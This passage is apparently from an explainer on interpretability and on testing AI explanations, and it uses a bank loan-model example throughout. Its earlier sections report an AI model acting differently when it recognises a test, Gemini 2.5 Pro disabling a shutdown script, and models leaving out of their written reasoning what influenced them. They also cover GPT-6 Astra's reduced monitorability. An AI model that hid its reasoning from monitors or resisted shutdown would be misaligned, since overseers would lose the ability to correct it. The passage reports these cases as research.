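All these methods try to untangle a model after training, but a model can also be trained to have fewer connections to untangle. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron was connected to only a few others. For simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they isolated a small set of connections that performed the task and confirmed this by disabling the rest.

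This is the nearest equivalent in language models to the readable loan model that Rudin recommends. However, sparse models need far more computing power than ordinary models to reach the same ability, and the ones in the paper were much less capable than commercial models, so a bank couldn't use one to read letters today. The work is more useful for showing that at least some of the tangle in language models' computations comes from how developers train them, not from the tasks themselves.

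### Full reverse engineering or useful tools

Because these methods have limits, researchers disagree about what interpretability should aim for. The ambitious aim is to reverse-engineer a network almost completely, so that specialists could describe its mechanisms much as they describe ordinary software. Nanda (2025) reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up this aim for a more modest one. The team now picks a specific safety problem, finds a measurable proxy task, and tries the simplest methods first.

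One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, mostly measuring how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features, but nobody knew how useful a given improvement in that score was. The results on practical tasks were disappointing. The team had expected probes built on sparse features to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Attempts to make models forget selected knowledge also went poorly. The autoencoders did help to discover things nobody was looking for, such as features that indicate whether a model has information about a person.

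Another reason was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted it, a technique called *steering*, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this much simpler method. Nanda (2025) uses the same case in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for tying research to concrete tasks.

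Sometimes the team didn't need to examine the activations. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. But when the researchers read its chain of thought, the model seemed confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Changing the prompt matters more than reading the chain of thought because it tested the explanation that the chain of thought had suggested.

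One commenter on the post objects to the change, arguing that the most important discoveries come from curiosity and that Newton or Darwin could not have named the practical use of their theories in advance. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that when researchers have to beat simple methods on a metric, the work that scores well survives, whether or not it produces understanding. The DeepMind team concedes that the first objection might be right and wants part of the field to continue basic research. But it replies that curiosity-driven work is already over-represented because researchers enjoy it, and that a falsifiable prediction about a model's internals can itself be the measurable task.

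For a specialist assessing a system, DeepMind's order of work is the better guide. The bank's auditor should delete a sentence from the letter, or clarify the instructions, before she pays for a transcoder. But this advice works best when somebody already knows what to ask, as in the Sonnet 4.5 case, where a suspicious 0% prompted the question. The case for exploring a model's internals without a fixed hypothesis is stronger when nobody suspects a fault, though neither camp can yet promise to find one that way.

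### Stated reasoning as an explanation

A language model will also explain its answers when asked. Lindsey and colleagues tested one such explanation after Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When asked how it had done this, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school.

The attribution graph instead showed one path estimating that the answer was near 92 and another computing that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. To test this, the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last digit. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92, so this explanation is incomplete, but it fits the evidence much better than the model's own account.

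Training can explain the mismatch. The model learned to describe addition from people's written descriptions of it, but it learned to add separately. In ISO/IEC's terms, its reply was a justification of the answer rather than a rationale.

Reasoning that a model writes *before* answering is more plausibly a rationale, since the answer can depend on it, but it can still mislead. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' cases, the model had a target answer from the start and worked backwards from it, inventing an intermediate value that would produce it. To a reader, the written reasoning would have looked like an ordinary calculation.

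#### Planting a hint

Researchers can measure one kind of omission from a model's written reasoning without looking inside the model. They ask a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and they check whether the written reasoning mentions this influence.

The bank could run the test on 200 employment letters by adding a note that a colleague thinks the applicant has worked for eight months. Suppose the answer changes to eight months for 50 letters, and the reasoning acknowledges the note in 20 of those. The acknowledgment rate is 40%. Dividing by all 200 letters would give a misleading 10%, because it would include letters where the note had no effect to acknowledge. The bank also needs to run the letters twice without the note. If 5 answers change to eight months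 between those runs, about 5 of the 50 changes may be due to chance.

Researchers must also decide what counts as an acknowledgement. A lenient count would include "The colleague's note agrees with my calculation", but a strict count would exclude it because it mentions the note while presenting the calculation as independent of it.

Anthropic's researchers ran tests of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, both trained to reason at length before answering, and found that the models' reasoning usually left out a hint that had changed the answer. Both models are now old, so the bank should test the one it uses. If that model's reasoning rarely mentions such hints, it is unreliable about hints. Frequent mentions would not show that it is reliable about other influences, such as a bias towards letters from well-known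 employers.

#### When the task forces the reasoning into the open

Written reasoning is most informative when the model can't do the task without it. In an ordinary language model, information moves only upwards through a fixed number of layers, even when attention carries it from one token to a later one. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than the layers can perform, the model has to output an intermediate result as text and then process that text starting from the first layer.

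Reading one start date from a letter takes few steps, so the model may have computed the answer before it writes any reasoning. Adding up the time spent in twelve jobs with gaps and overlaps takes many more steps, and the model will probably have to write down running totals. To check whether the model uses these totals, the auditor can change one from 14 months to 20, let the model continue from there and look at the final answer. If the answer rises by 6 months, the model used the written total. If it stays the same, the model either corrected the error or was not relying on the text.

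When a model has to write down the steps of a long calculation to complete it, those steps become visible, but the model can still leave out some of what influenced them. For example, it may show the exact totals it used without explaining why it excluded a job that should have counted.

The argument also depends on the model's design. A *looped* transformer passes information through the same layers several times, which lets it do more consecutive steps before it writes anything. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at OpenAI's use of this technique in GPT-6 Astra. They mainly feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until models' reasoning became completely opaque, not that Astra's own reasoning had necessarily become harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher,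 urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

#### The fall in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

*Monitorability* is how well someone can detect what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The model's documentation, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it at most output lengths.

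OpenAI based these findings largely on tests in which it instructed the model to avoid detection, so they show what Astra can do when told to, rather than how often it does so unprompted. The company found no evidence of hidden messages in the reasoning and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits the argument about consecutive steps, but OpenAI presents it only as an indication.

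OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. How strongly this result supports the claim depends on how the monitor produced the flags. If it relied partly on the written reasoning, a model whose reasoning revealed less would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. Flags based only on the model's actions would not have this weakness. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

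The same caution applies to METR's labels for the agents' motives, which record the reasons the agents wrote down but can't show that those reasons caused the attack.

### What each kind of evidence supports

For the disputed letter, the auditor might find that the model's reasoning mentions a probation period, that a probe detects probation in the activations, and that suppressing the probation direction changes the answer from eight months to fourteen. Only the last finding shows that the model's handling of probation affected the result. The table lists the claim each kind of evidence supports and what she would need to make a stronger one.

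| Evidence | What the auditor can say | What a stronger claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| A probe works on new letters | The activations contain information about probation | An intervention to show that the model uses it |
| A sparse feature is active | The letter resembles the texts that activate this feature | Texts chosen to prove the feature's label wrong |
| An attribution graph links probation to the answer | This is a plausible mechanism for this letter | Interventions in the original model |
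| An intervention changes the answer as predicted | The representation affects the answer to this letter | The same test on other letters, and with unrelated features |
| The Jacobian lens lists "probation" | The activation tends to lead the model to say this word | An intervention on that word's direction |
| Another model describes the activation in a sentence | There is a lead to follow | Independent evidence for what the sentence claims |
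| The written reasoning mentions probation | The model gave this reason | An edit to the reasoning or the letter, followed by a rerun |
| The reasoning usually admits a planted hint | It is fairly open about this kind of hint | Tests with other kinds of influence |

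## Checking that an explanation matches what the system does

To meet the bank's second criterion, the explanation must predict, with a mean error of at most 3 percentage points, the effect of resetting one input factor. How convincing the explanation sounds does not affect whether it meets this criterion. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* that if somebody replaced the system with one that decides differently, the same explanation would be just as convincing but no longer true.

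Checking an explanation's fidelity has to involve the model. If the model has only three yes-or-no inputs, an auditor can run all eight possible records through it and compare the results with the explanation. A pedestrian detector or a language model has too many possible inputs for this, so researchers have developed less direct checks.

### Randomising the weights or the labels

An explanation of a trained model should depend on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of this, which a method fails if its saliency maps hardly change. In the first, they replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and remade an image's saliency map after each step. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised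 over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed the weight test. Its maps stayed the same even when every weight was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without using a trained model. A developer debugging a network with these maps could have mistaken the outline of a bird for the features the network relied on. Ordinary gradients passed the test. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The bird remained visible in the map, but the positive and negative scores no longer matched the original ones.

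Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods that fail their tests are unsuitable for debugging. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* later repeated the tests and found that every method it examined that leaves gradients unmodified responded to random weights. But other researchers have found serious problems with the tests.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) attribute some failed sanity checks to the choice of images. If a handwritten digit is the only thing in an image, a correct map highlights the digit, and a random network's map may do the same. When they used images for which the correct map had to differ from a random network's, guided backpropagation passed.

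Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that a method can also pass the randomisation test for a bad reason. Two maps of pure noise don't resemble each other, so a method that produces noise scores very well. Randomising only the layers near the output can also count against a faithful method. If the untouched early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, a faithful map should leave it out both before and after randomisation, but the test penalises that similarity. In their experiments, guided backpropagation did worse on the test than gradients or integrated gradients, but was clearly better at finding the areas that changed the network's output when blurred.

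Changes to these checks have helped only partly. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two. The first averages each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. The second randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes. On that measure, none of ten methods was consistently best across four combinations of network and data. Results also depend on how the maps are compared. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising the last three layers of an image network left one method's maps almost identical by rank correlation (about 1.00) but clearly different by structural similarity (about 0.45 to 0.56).

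A network with random weights is more useful as a control than as a pass-fail test of an explanation. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) studied networks that plan vehicle routes. Disturbing the location that a gradient method ranked highest changed the trained networks' decisions about half the time. In one design, decisions changed only 1.7 times as often with trained weights as with random weights, while in other designs the ratio was 3.5 or more. Part of what the method highlighted in the first design therefore came from the network's architecture rather than from training.

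For the loan model, Shapley values would almost certainly pass a random-weights test, because they are calculated from the model's outputs, which random weights would change. Passing wouldn't show that the scores of 12, 18 and 2 are accurate.

### Removing the factors named as important

If an explanation has identified the factors that matter, removing them should change the output quickly. In a *deletion* test, the tester removes factors from most to least important according to the explanation and tracks the output. An *insertion* test starts with everything removed and restores the most important factors first. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) applied both tests to 30 series of sales figures and compared the explanation's order with a random one. The explanation would have failed if its order had changed the forecasts no faster than the random order did, but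 it changed them much faster.

The Shapley values for the loan rank late payments first, debt second and short employment third. Resetting the factors in that order gives the following estimates.

| Number of factors reset | Estimate in the Shapley order | Average estimate in random order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 42% |
| 1 | 18% | 27.3% |
| 2 | 12% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% |

The explanation easily beats the random order. But scores of 29 for late payments, 2 for debt and 1 for short employment would do equally well, because the test uses only the ranking. A developer who wants to know how far the estimate will fall also needs the sizes of the scores to be right.

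Removing part of an input can also change the output just because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with a constant colour. An image network's accuracy fell from about 77% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached about 64%. Most of the original fall therefore happened because the altered photographs were unlike the first network's training data, not because information was lost.

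One test of an explanation is to remove the pixels it ranks as important from the training and test images, retrain the network and measure how much accuracy the network loses. By this measure, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than a random ranking. Only certain methods that combine many noisy versions of an explanation did better.

A drawback of retraining is that it produces a different model from the one under investigation. Suppose the bank removes late payments and retrains. The new model may get nearly the same information from debt and lose hardly any accuracy, even if the original relied heavily on late payments. Hooker and colleagues recognise that redundant inputs cause this problem, and recommend removing different proportions of the inputs to look for a sudden drop in accuracy. The loan auditor should instead keep the original model and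 replace the late-payment values with realistic alternatives.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) combines the two concerns in its definition of a faithful attribution. The scores must predict the effects of a specified set of changes within a stated tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for inputs altered in that way. The bank's criterion has a tolerance but does not cover the altered inputs. The bank should at least report separately on resets that create records unlike those of its applicants, such as high debt with a clean payment history.

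### Testing similar inputs

The auditor first repeats the analysis with several random seeds to measure sampling noise, then makes small changes to the record and recalculates the estimate and the explanation. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting a randomisation check, a measure of fidelity and at least one measure of stability, such as the largest change in the explanation over many small changes to the input.

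Suppose two applicants differ by a trivial amount of debt and the model outputs 42% for both, but the explanation assigns debt 12 points for one and 3 for the other. Before blaming the explanation method, the auditor should check whether the model's output changes sharply on one of the altered records the method used to calculate those points.

Another version changes something that can't affect the decision. Hooker and colleagues describe a test by other researchers that checks whether irrelevant changes can manipulate an explanation. For the loan model, the auditor could add an application number that the model never uses. The application number should score zero, and the other scores should stay the same.

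Attribution methods whose scores vary smoothly can give wrong advice near a decision boundary, where the change an applicant needs to make switches direction and the scores should change with it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) reports that Fokkema and colleagues proved this.

### Planting a known mechanism

Nobody knows the true explanation of most trained networks, so none of these checks can compare a proposed explanation with the true one. Researchers can make that comparison by building a model whose mechanism they already know.

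Yona and Greenfeld tested saliency maps on pictures of handwritten digits, adding a rectangle or a circle to some of them. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, both to 99% accuracy. A correct map has to highlight the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, even when both receive the same picture. Ordinary gradients and guided backpropagation both succeeded, including on pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only the espresso determined the label.

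Planting a known mechanism can expose a faulty test as well as a faulty explanation. Hooker and colleagues created artificial data with 16 factors, only 4 of them informative, and deliberately ranked the 12 useless factors as most important. In an ordinary removal test, which doesn't retrain the model, accuracy soon fell, so the worst possible ranking appeared to work. When they retrained the model after removing factors, accuracy held up until all 12 useless factors (75% of the total) were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

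*Tracr* (Lindner and colleagues, 2023) translates short, readable programs into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know what each part does. They can then test whether an interpretability method recovers the program.

The bank could make copies of its loan model and plant a fault in some of them, such as an extra 15 points for applications from one branch. The explanation method should identify the branch in the faulty copies and nothing unusual in the others. The bank needs the sound copies because a method that always reports a fault would find every planted one. It must also confirm that each fault affects the model's estimates. Success proves only that the method can find faults like those. A fault that develops during training may be harder to find because it may spread over many weights and depend on several factors at once.

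### A limit on attributions that add up

Some failures would occur even with perfect calculations and carefully chosen settings. Bilodeau and colleagues studied attribution methods with two properties. *Completeness* means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. *Linearity* means that if the model adds up a separate function of each factor, each factor's score depends only on its own function. SHAP, the most widely used software for Shapley values, and integrated gradients have both properties.

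The theorem concerns how the output would change if one factor changed within a limited range around its present value. It assumes that the factor is continuous, though the proof extends to factors with many discrete values. The baseline must include values outside that range. The model must also belong to a class, such as ordinary neural networks, that is flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and differently further away.

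Under these assumptions, any score for a factor can occur with any model behaviour near the applicant. Suppose the estimate depends only on debt, which is 0 for the reference applicant and 1 for the real one. In one model, the estimate rises steadily from 10% to 22%. In another, it rises from 10% to 30% when debt is 0.8, then falls to 22% at 1 and keeps falling. Completeness requires debt to have a score of 12 in both models. Yet paying off a little debt would lower the first estimate and raise the second.

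A specialist who knows only the score can't tell which of the two models she has. In the worst case, no rule for interpreting the scores will distinguish the models' behaviours more reliably than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the results, although values near zero don't establish that.

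To test whether the problem arises in real networks, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular data sets, including one on credit approval, and three image data sets. They used each method's scores to predict whether raising or lowering a factor would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the factor at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

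The theorem still allows several options. If a model is linear, common attribution methods recover its behaviour exactly. Gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. Specialists can also run the model repeatedly with altered inputs. If they know a limit on how fast the output can change, they can get results as accurate as they like with enough runs. In one example with ten factors, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of cases in which the output was sensitive to them, without false alarms. That many runs takes little computation for a loan model but could take a great deal for a large language model. The theorem also does not rule out using Shapley values to divide up the 32-point difference between two applicants, which is a different task from predicting the effect of a change.

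### When methods disagree

Two explanations can pass the same test and still disagree. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* measured how often gradients, integrated gradients and a related method called DeepLIFT found the location whose disturbance changed the decision. Their average success rates were within 2 percentage points of each other, but the methods disagreed about which groups of inputs mattered most, so a person's understanding of the network would have depended on which explanation they saw.

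In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied conflicts between explanation methods. They interviewed data scientists and measured whether popular methods selected the same top factors, ranked them in the same order and gave them the same signs. The methods often disagreed, and practitioners often resolved the conflict with ad hoc rules. Such rules are risky because, for example, an investigator who chooses the explanation that matches their expectations is less likely to find an unexpected fault.

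The loan applicant's debt scores 12, 14 or 18 points depending on the method, but the methods measure different things, so averaging the scores would not help. If the auditor wants to know the effect of a particular change, she can measure it by making that change and rerunning the system. How to divide an interaction between two factors is a matter of convention that no run can determine, so she should report the interaction itself.

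### The same problems inside neural networks

Explanations based on activations need similar controls. Adebayo and colleagues point out that even a network with random weights can represent its inputs in useful ways, so a probe may work on a network that has learned nothing. Suppose the bank's probe detects probation periods with 95% accuracy from its language model's activations and 93% from those of a copy with random weights. The 95% would then be very weak evidence that the model had learned anything about probation.

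Sparse autoencoders can also produce plausible explanations of untrained models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, then used software to label the features and score the labels. The features looked about as interpretable as those from trained models, probably because random weights still turn different words into different activations. A feature can therefore respond clearly to one word even though the model has learned nothing, so a feature with a sensible label still needs to be tested with an intervention.

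Attribution scores are only a modest substitute for changing a system's features directly and measuring the effects. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the two approaches on 116 sparse features. SHAP's importance ranking had a correlation of roughly 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects, and its scores did not reliably indicate their direction.

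Interventions don't always identify a single mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions and searched systematically for possible explanations. They found different circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, different interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network under causal tests.

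The loan model shows how this can happen. The earlier formula includes the term 12 × D × L, but 12 times *the smaller of* D and L fits all eight estimates equally well. The auditor can tell the two formulas apart by testing an applicant halfway along both scales, with employment at the reference value, because the first gives 22% and the second 25%. But if two networks always return the same estimates and calculate them in different steps, no number of ordinary runs will reveal which steps a network uses. She would have to change its internal values, and even then, more than one explanation might fit.

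Whether she needs to choose between the remaining explanations depends on what the bank wants to do. If they all predict the same result from a proposed repair, the developers can test the repair without knowing which explanation is right. If the predictions differ, trying the repair on a copy of the model is a good way to rule some of them out.

### Scoring the loan explanation

The table shows the results of the bank's fidelity test for the applicant with the 42% estimate. The first row shows how many percentage points the estimate actually fell after each reset, and the other rows show the falls that the explanations predict.

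| Explanation | Debt | Late payments | Short employment | Mean error for one reset | Debt and late payments together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Actual change* | 18 | 24 | 2 | | 30 |
| Shapley values | 12 | 18 | 2 | 4 | 30 |
| LIME, weight halved for each factor reset | 14 | 20 | 2 | 2.7 | 34 |
| LIME, weight cut to a tenth for each factor reset | 16.9 | 22.9 | 2 | 0.7 | 39.8 |
| Separate effects plus interaction | 18 | 24 | 2 | 0 | 30 |

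The Shapley values, used as predictions, are off by 6, 6 and 0 points. The mean error is 4 points, so the explanation fails the 3-point criterion for this applicant.

No other way of dividing the 32 points into three scores would pass. The three actual changes add up to 44, so scores that add up to 32 must differ from them by at least 12 points in total, or 4 on average. This limit applies to integrated gradients and to every other complete method that gives each factor a single score.

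Both LIME explanations pass the bank's criterion, but they do badly when the tester resets debt and late payments together, because they count the interaction between the two twice. The criterion covers only single resets and would miss this error, so the bank should add some tests that reset two inputs together.

The last explanation combines the separate effects of 6, 12 and 2 points with the 12-point interaction between debt and late payments. Resetting debt removes 6 + 12 = 18 points, and resetting late payments removes 12 + 12 = 24. The predictions for resetting each of the three factors alone are exact, and so is the prediction for resetting the pair.

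This perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the four numbers come from the same runs the tester used to check them. The criterion also requires an average over many applicants. The bank should test the explanation on new records, including some in which debt falls only part of the way. A model with more factors would need a longer explanation, since 20 factors form 190 pairs. If the bank reports only the largest interactions, it has to repeat the fidelity test on the shortened explanation, because its specialists will use that version.

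## Testing whether specialists understand the system

The explanation that did best in the fidelity test consists of four numbers: 6 points for debt, 12 for late payments, 2 for short employment, and 12 more when high debt and late payments occur together. A specialist could still overlook the last number and expect resetting the applicant's debt to lower the 42% estimate by 6 points, when it would fall by 18. The bank's third criterion therefore requires the explanation to improve specialists' accuracy in predicting the model, with the lower end of the 95% interval for that improvement at 5 points or more.

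Schuff and colleagues explain such failures using the psychologist Denis Hilton's distinction between two steps in an explanation, finding the causes and then communicating them. The communication can fail even when the causes are right. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant properties such as word length distorted what people understood from heat maps laid over text.

Asking people whether they understood a system is a poor way to find out whether they did. Schuff and colleagues report a 2020 study by Buçinca and others that compared two decision support systems. Participants trusted one more and rated it as more helpful, but performed significantly better with the other, and their ratings did not predict their performance. Trust is also a poor measure of understanding. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) studied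 1,511 online participants, all lay users, and found that feedback on how predictions had turned out raised trust without a matching gain in performance.

### Accuracy on new cases

A better measure is what people can do with an explanation. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) defines a program's comprehensibility, for a given population, as people's mean accuracy when they study the program briefly and then use it from memory to classify new material. That material must be a random sample from everything the program covers. The definition is modelled on school comprehension tests, in which children read a passage and answer questions about it, including some that require inference.

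The definition grew out of three criteria for machine learning that Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, proposed in 1988. A *weak* learner makes better predictions as it receives more data. A *strong* learner also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form, such as rules. An *ultra-strong* learner also teaches its hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied only the training data. Most modern machine learning meets only the weak criterion.

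Muggleton and colleagues tested the ultra-strong criterion with a system that learns logical rules from examples. They disguised the relation "grandparent" as a problem in fictitious chemistry so that participants could not use what they knew about families. Participants could not work out the relation from the examples, but they could apply the system's rule correctly. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls this the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong learning. The result may not carry over to explanations in ordinary prose. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that explanations written by language models are not yet enough to teach people a strategy for active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to ask about.

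Based on Michie's comparison, the bank should have both the test group and the control group study the same example records with the model's estimates, but give only the test group the explanation. If the control group received nothing, the bank could not tell whether a gain came from the explanation or from the examples.

The definition also makes comprehensibility depend on who is reading. In another experiment, Muggleton and colleagues wrote short programs for family relations in the language Prolog, hid each relation behind the name "p", and asked participants seven questions about each program. In a pilot with 16 computer science students at Imperial College London, 13 answered every question correctly. The main experiment used 78 cognitive science students at Osnabrück, who knew less Prolog. On the program for "ancestor", the 32 who worked out what "p" meant averaged 5.75 correct answers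 out of 7, and the 39 who named it wrongly averaged 3.08. The bank's developers may therefore understand an explanation that its external auditor does not, so the bank should recruit test participants from the group that will use the explanation.

Given the gap between 5.75 and 3.08, any such test could usefully include a quick extra question that asks specialists to say in a few words what the rule does. Naming the relation may have helped the students to answer, or the better students may have done both well. The experiment was also more lenient than the definition, because the program appeared again beside the first question. This is arguably more realistic for an auditor, who will have the file open while she works.

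### Predicting, finding faults and choosing repairs

A *prediction test* applies the definition almost directly. Specialists study the explanation and then predict what the model will return for records they have not seen. A specialist who sees an applicant's Shapley values and the baseline can add them to get the estimate without understanding the model, so the explanation must cover other applicants or the model in general.

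Good predictions don't guarantee that a specialist knows how the model works. Someone who relied on the debt-only approximation described earlier could do well on this test and still look for a fault in the wrong place.

A *fault test* checks this more directly. The bank could reuse its copies of the loan model, some sound and some with a planted fault, such as the extra 15 points for one branch. Specialists examine each copy without knowing whether it has a fault or what kind to expect. Their score should count the sound copies they clear as well as the faults they find.

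In a *repair test*, specialists know that something is wrong and have to choose what to do about it. Suppose a copy of the model was trained on records of late payments caused by a failure in the bank's own system. The specialists could correct those records and retrain the model, cap the effect of late payments, remove that factor or ask for more evidence. The developers then make each repair on a copy and measure the resulting estimates, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of which repair is best. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites work by Kulesza and others linking a more accurate mental model of a system to better debugging. Predicting what a system will do and repairing it are thus related skills, but a bank that needs developers to repair its model should test repair directly.

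### Data scientists using explanation tools

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) describes a study that was close to a fault test. Each of 11 data scientists at a large technology company received US census records from 1994, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and one of two tools. Six had an additive model with readable curves, and five had SHAP, applied to a model made of decision trees.

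The researchers had built four common flaws into the data and asked about two other problems. For example, they had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, as somebody might when filling in missing values. This made the model's predictions jump at age 38, and the tools' charts showed the jump, but only 4 of the 11 participants noticed anything odd. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category under three names. On average, they identified about 2.5 of the six problems, although the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

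They were still confident, rating their understanding of the charts 5.6 out of 7 on average. One participant saw the jump at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Some said they trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

In one question, which resembled a repair test, the researchers showed explanations for 20 people whom the model had misclassified and asked how to improve the model. Twenty cases are too few to answer this well, and 8 of the 11 data scientists recognised that. It was also the only question on which average confidence dropped below 5. So these data scientists could doubt a conclusion when the task was plainly too hard, but a clear chart made them less critical.

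Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with some experience of machine learning. About half saw explanations in which the researchers had rearranged the names of the input factors so that the least important ones appeared at the top. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for deployment as the others did. About two-thirds of all participants gave the model a high rating for deployment. More experienced participants were less likely to accept explanations that made no sense.

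The survey required only a self-rating of at least 3 out of 7 for experience, and participants could not explore the data themselves, so a bank's validation team might do better. Still, people recommended a model despite their doubts about it, which is a warning about approval decisions. The survey also adds to the case for readable models, because people with the additive model read the charts more accurately and with less mental effort than people with SHAP. The two underlying models were different but almost equally accurate (0.907 and 0.904).

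### Faults that nobody has mentioned

Each interview question pointed the data scientists to the part of the data that contained the problem, but auditors often have no such hint. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured how much difference such a hint makes. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to assess models that identify dog breeds.

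Some of the models relied on a *spurious signal*, something in the picture that has no real connection with the breed. The signals were a tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. The researchers counted a model as faulty only if adding the signal to other pictures switched its answer to the class associated with that signal more than 85% of the time, and as sound only if this happened less than 10% of the time.

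Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one of two groups that there might be spurious signals. Participants saw either predictions alone or one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of a picture. TCAV measures how much a chosen concept, such as stripes, affects the output. The third used influence functions to list the most influential training pictures. The table gives the median ratings.

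| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, the explanations lowered the rating of the faulty models from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, so no group clearly rejected a faulty model. With influential training pictures, the median rating was 3 in every condition, so by this measure the pictures did not help people tell a faulty model from a sound one. Only TCAV with a warning brought the rating down to 2. This makes sense, because TCAV reports only on concepts that somebody has thought to test. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can help practitioners confirm that a model relies on a visible signal they already suspect.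 The blurred background was harder to detect even when the researchers tested for it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a follow-up, is more hopeful about some methods and proposes a way to compare how well they reveal an unknown signal. Even if a method reveals the signal, an investigator still has to notice it and draw the right conclusion. The bank should therefore give its specialists no hint of the planted fault. If they already suspect the branch, the test would measure how well they confirm a suspicion, which is easier than finding an unknown fault in a new model.

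### Auditing games with language models

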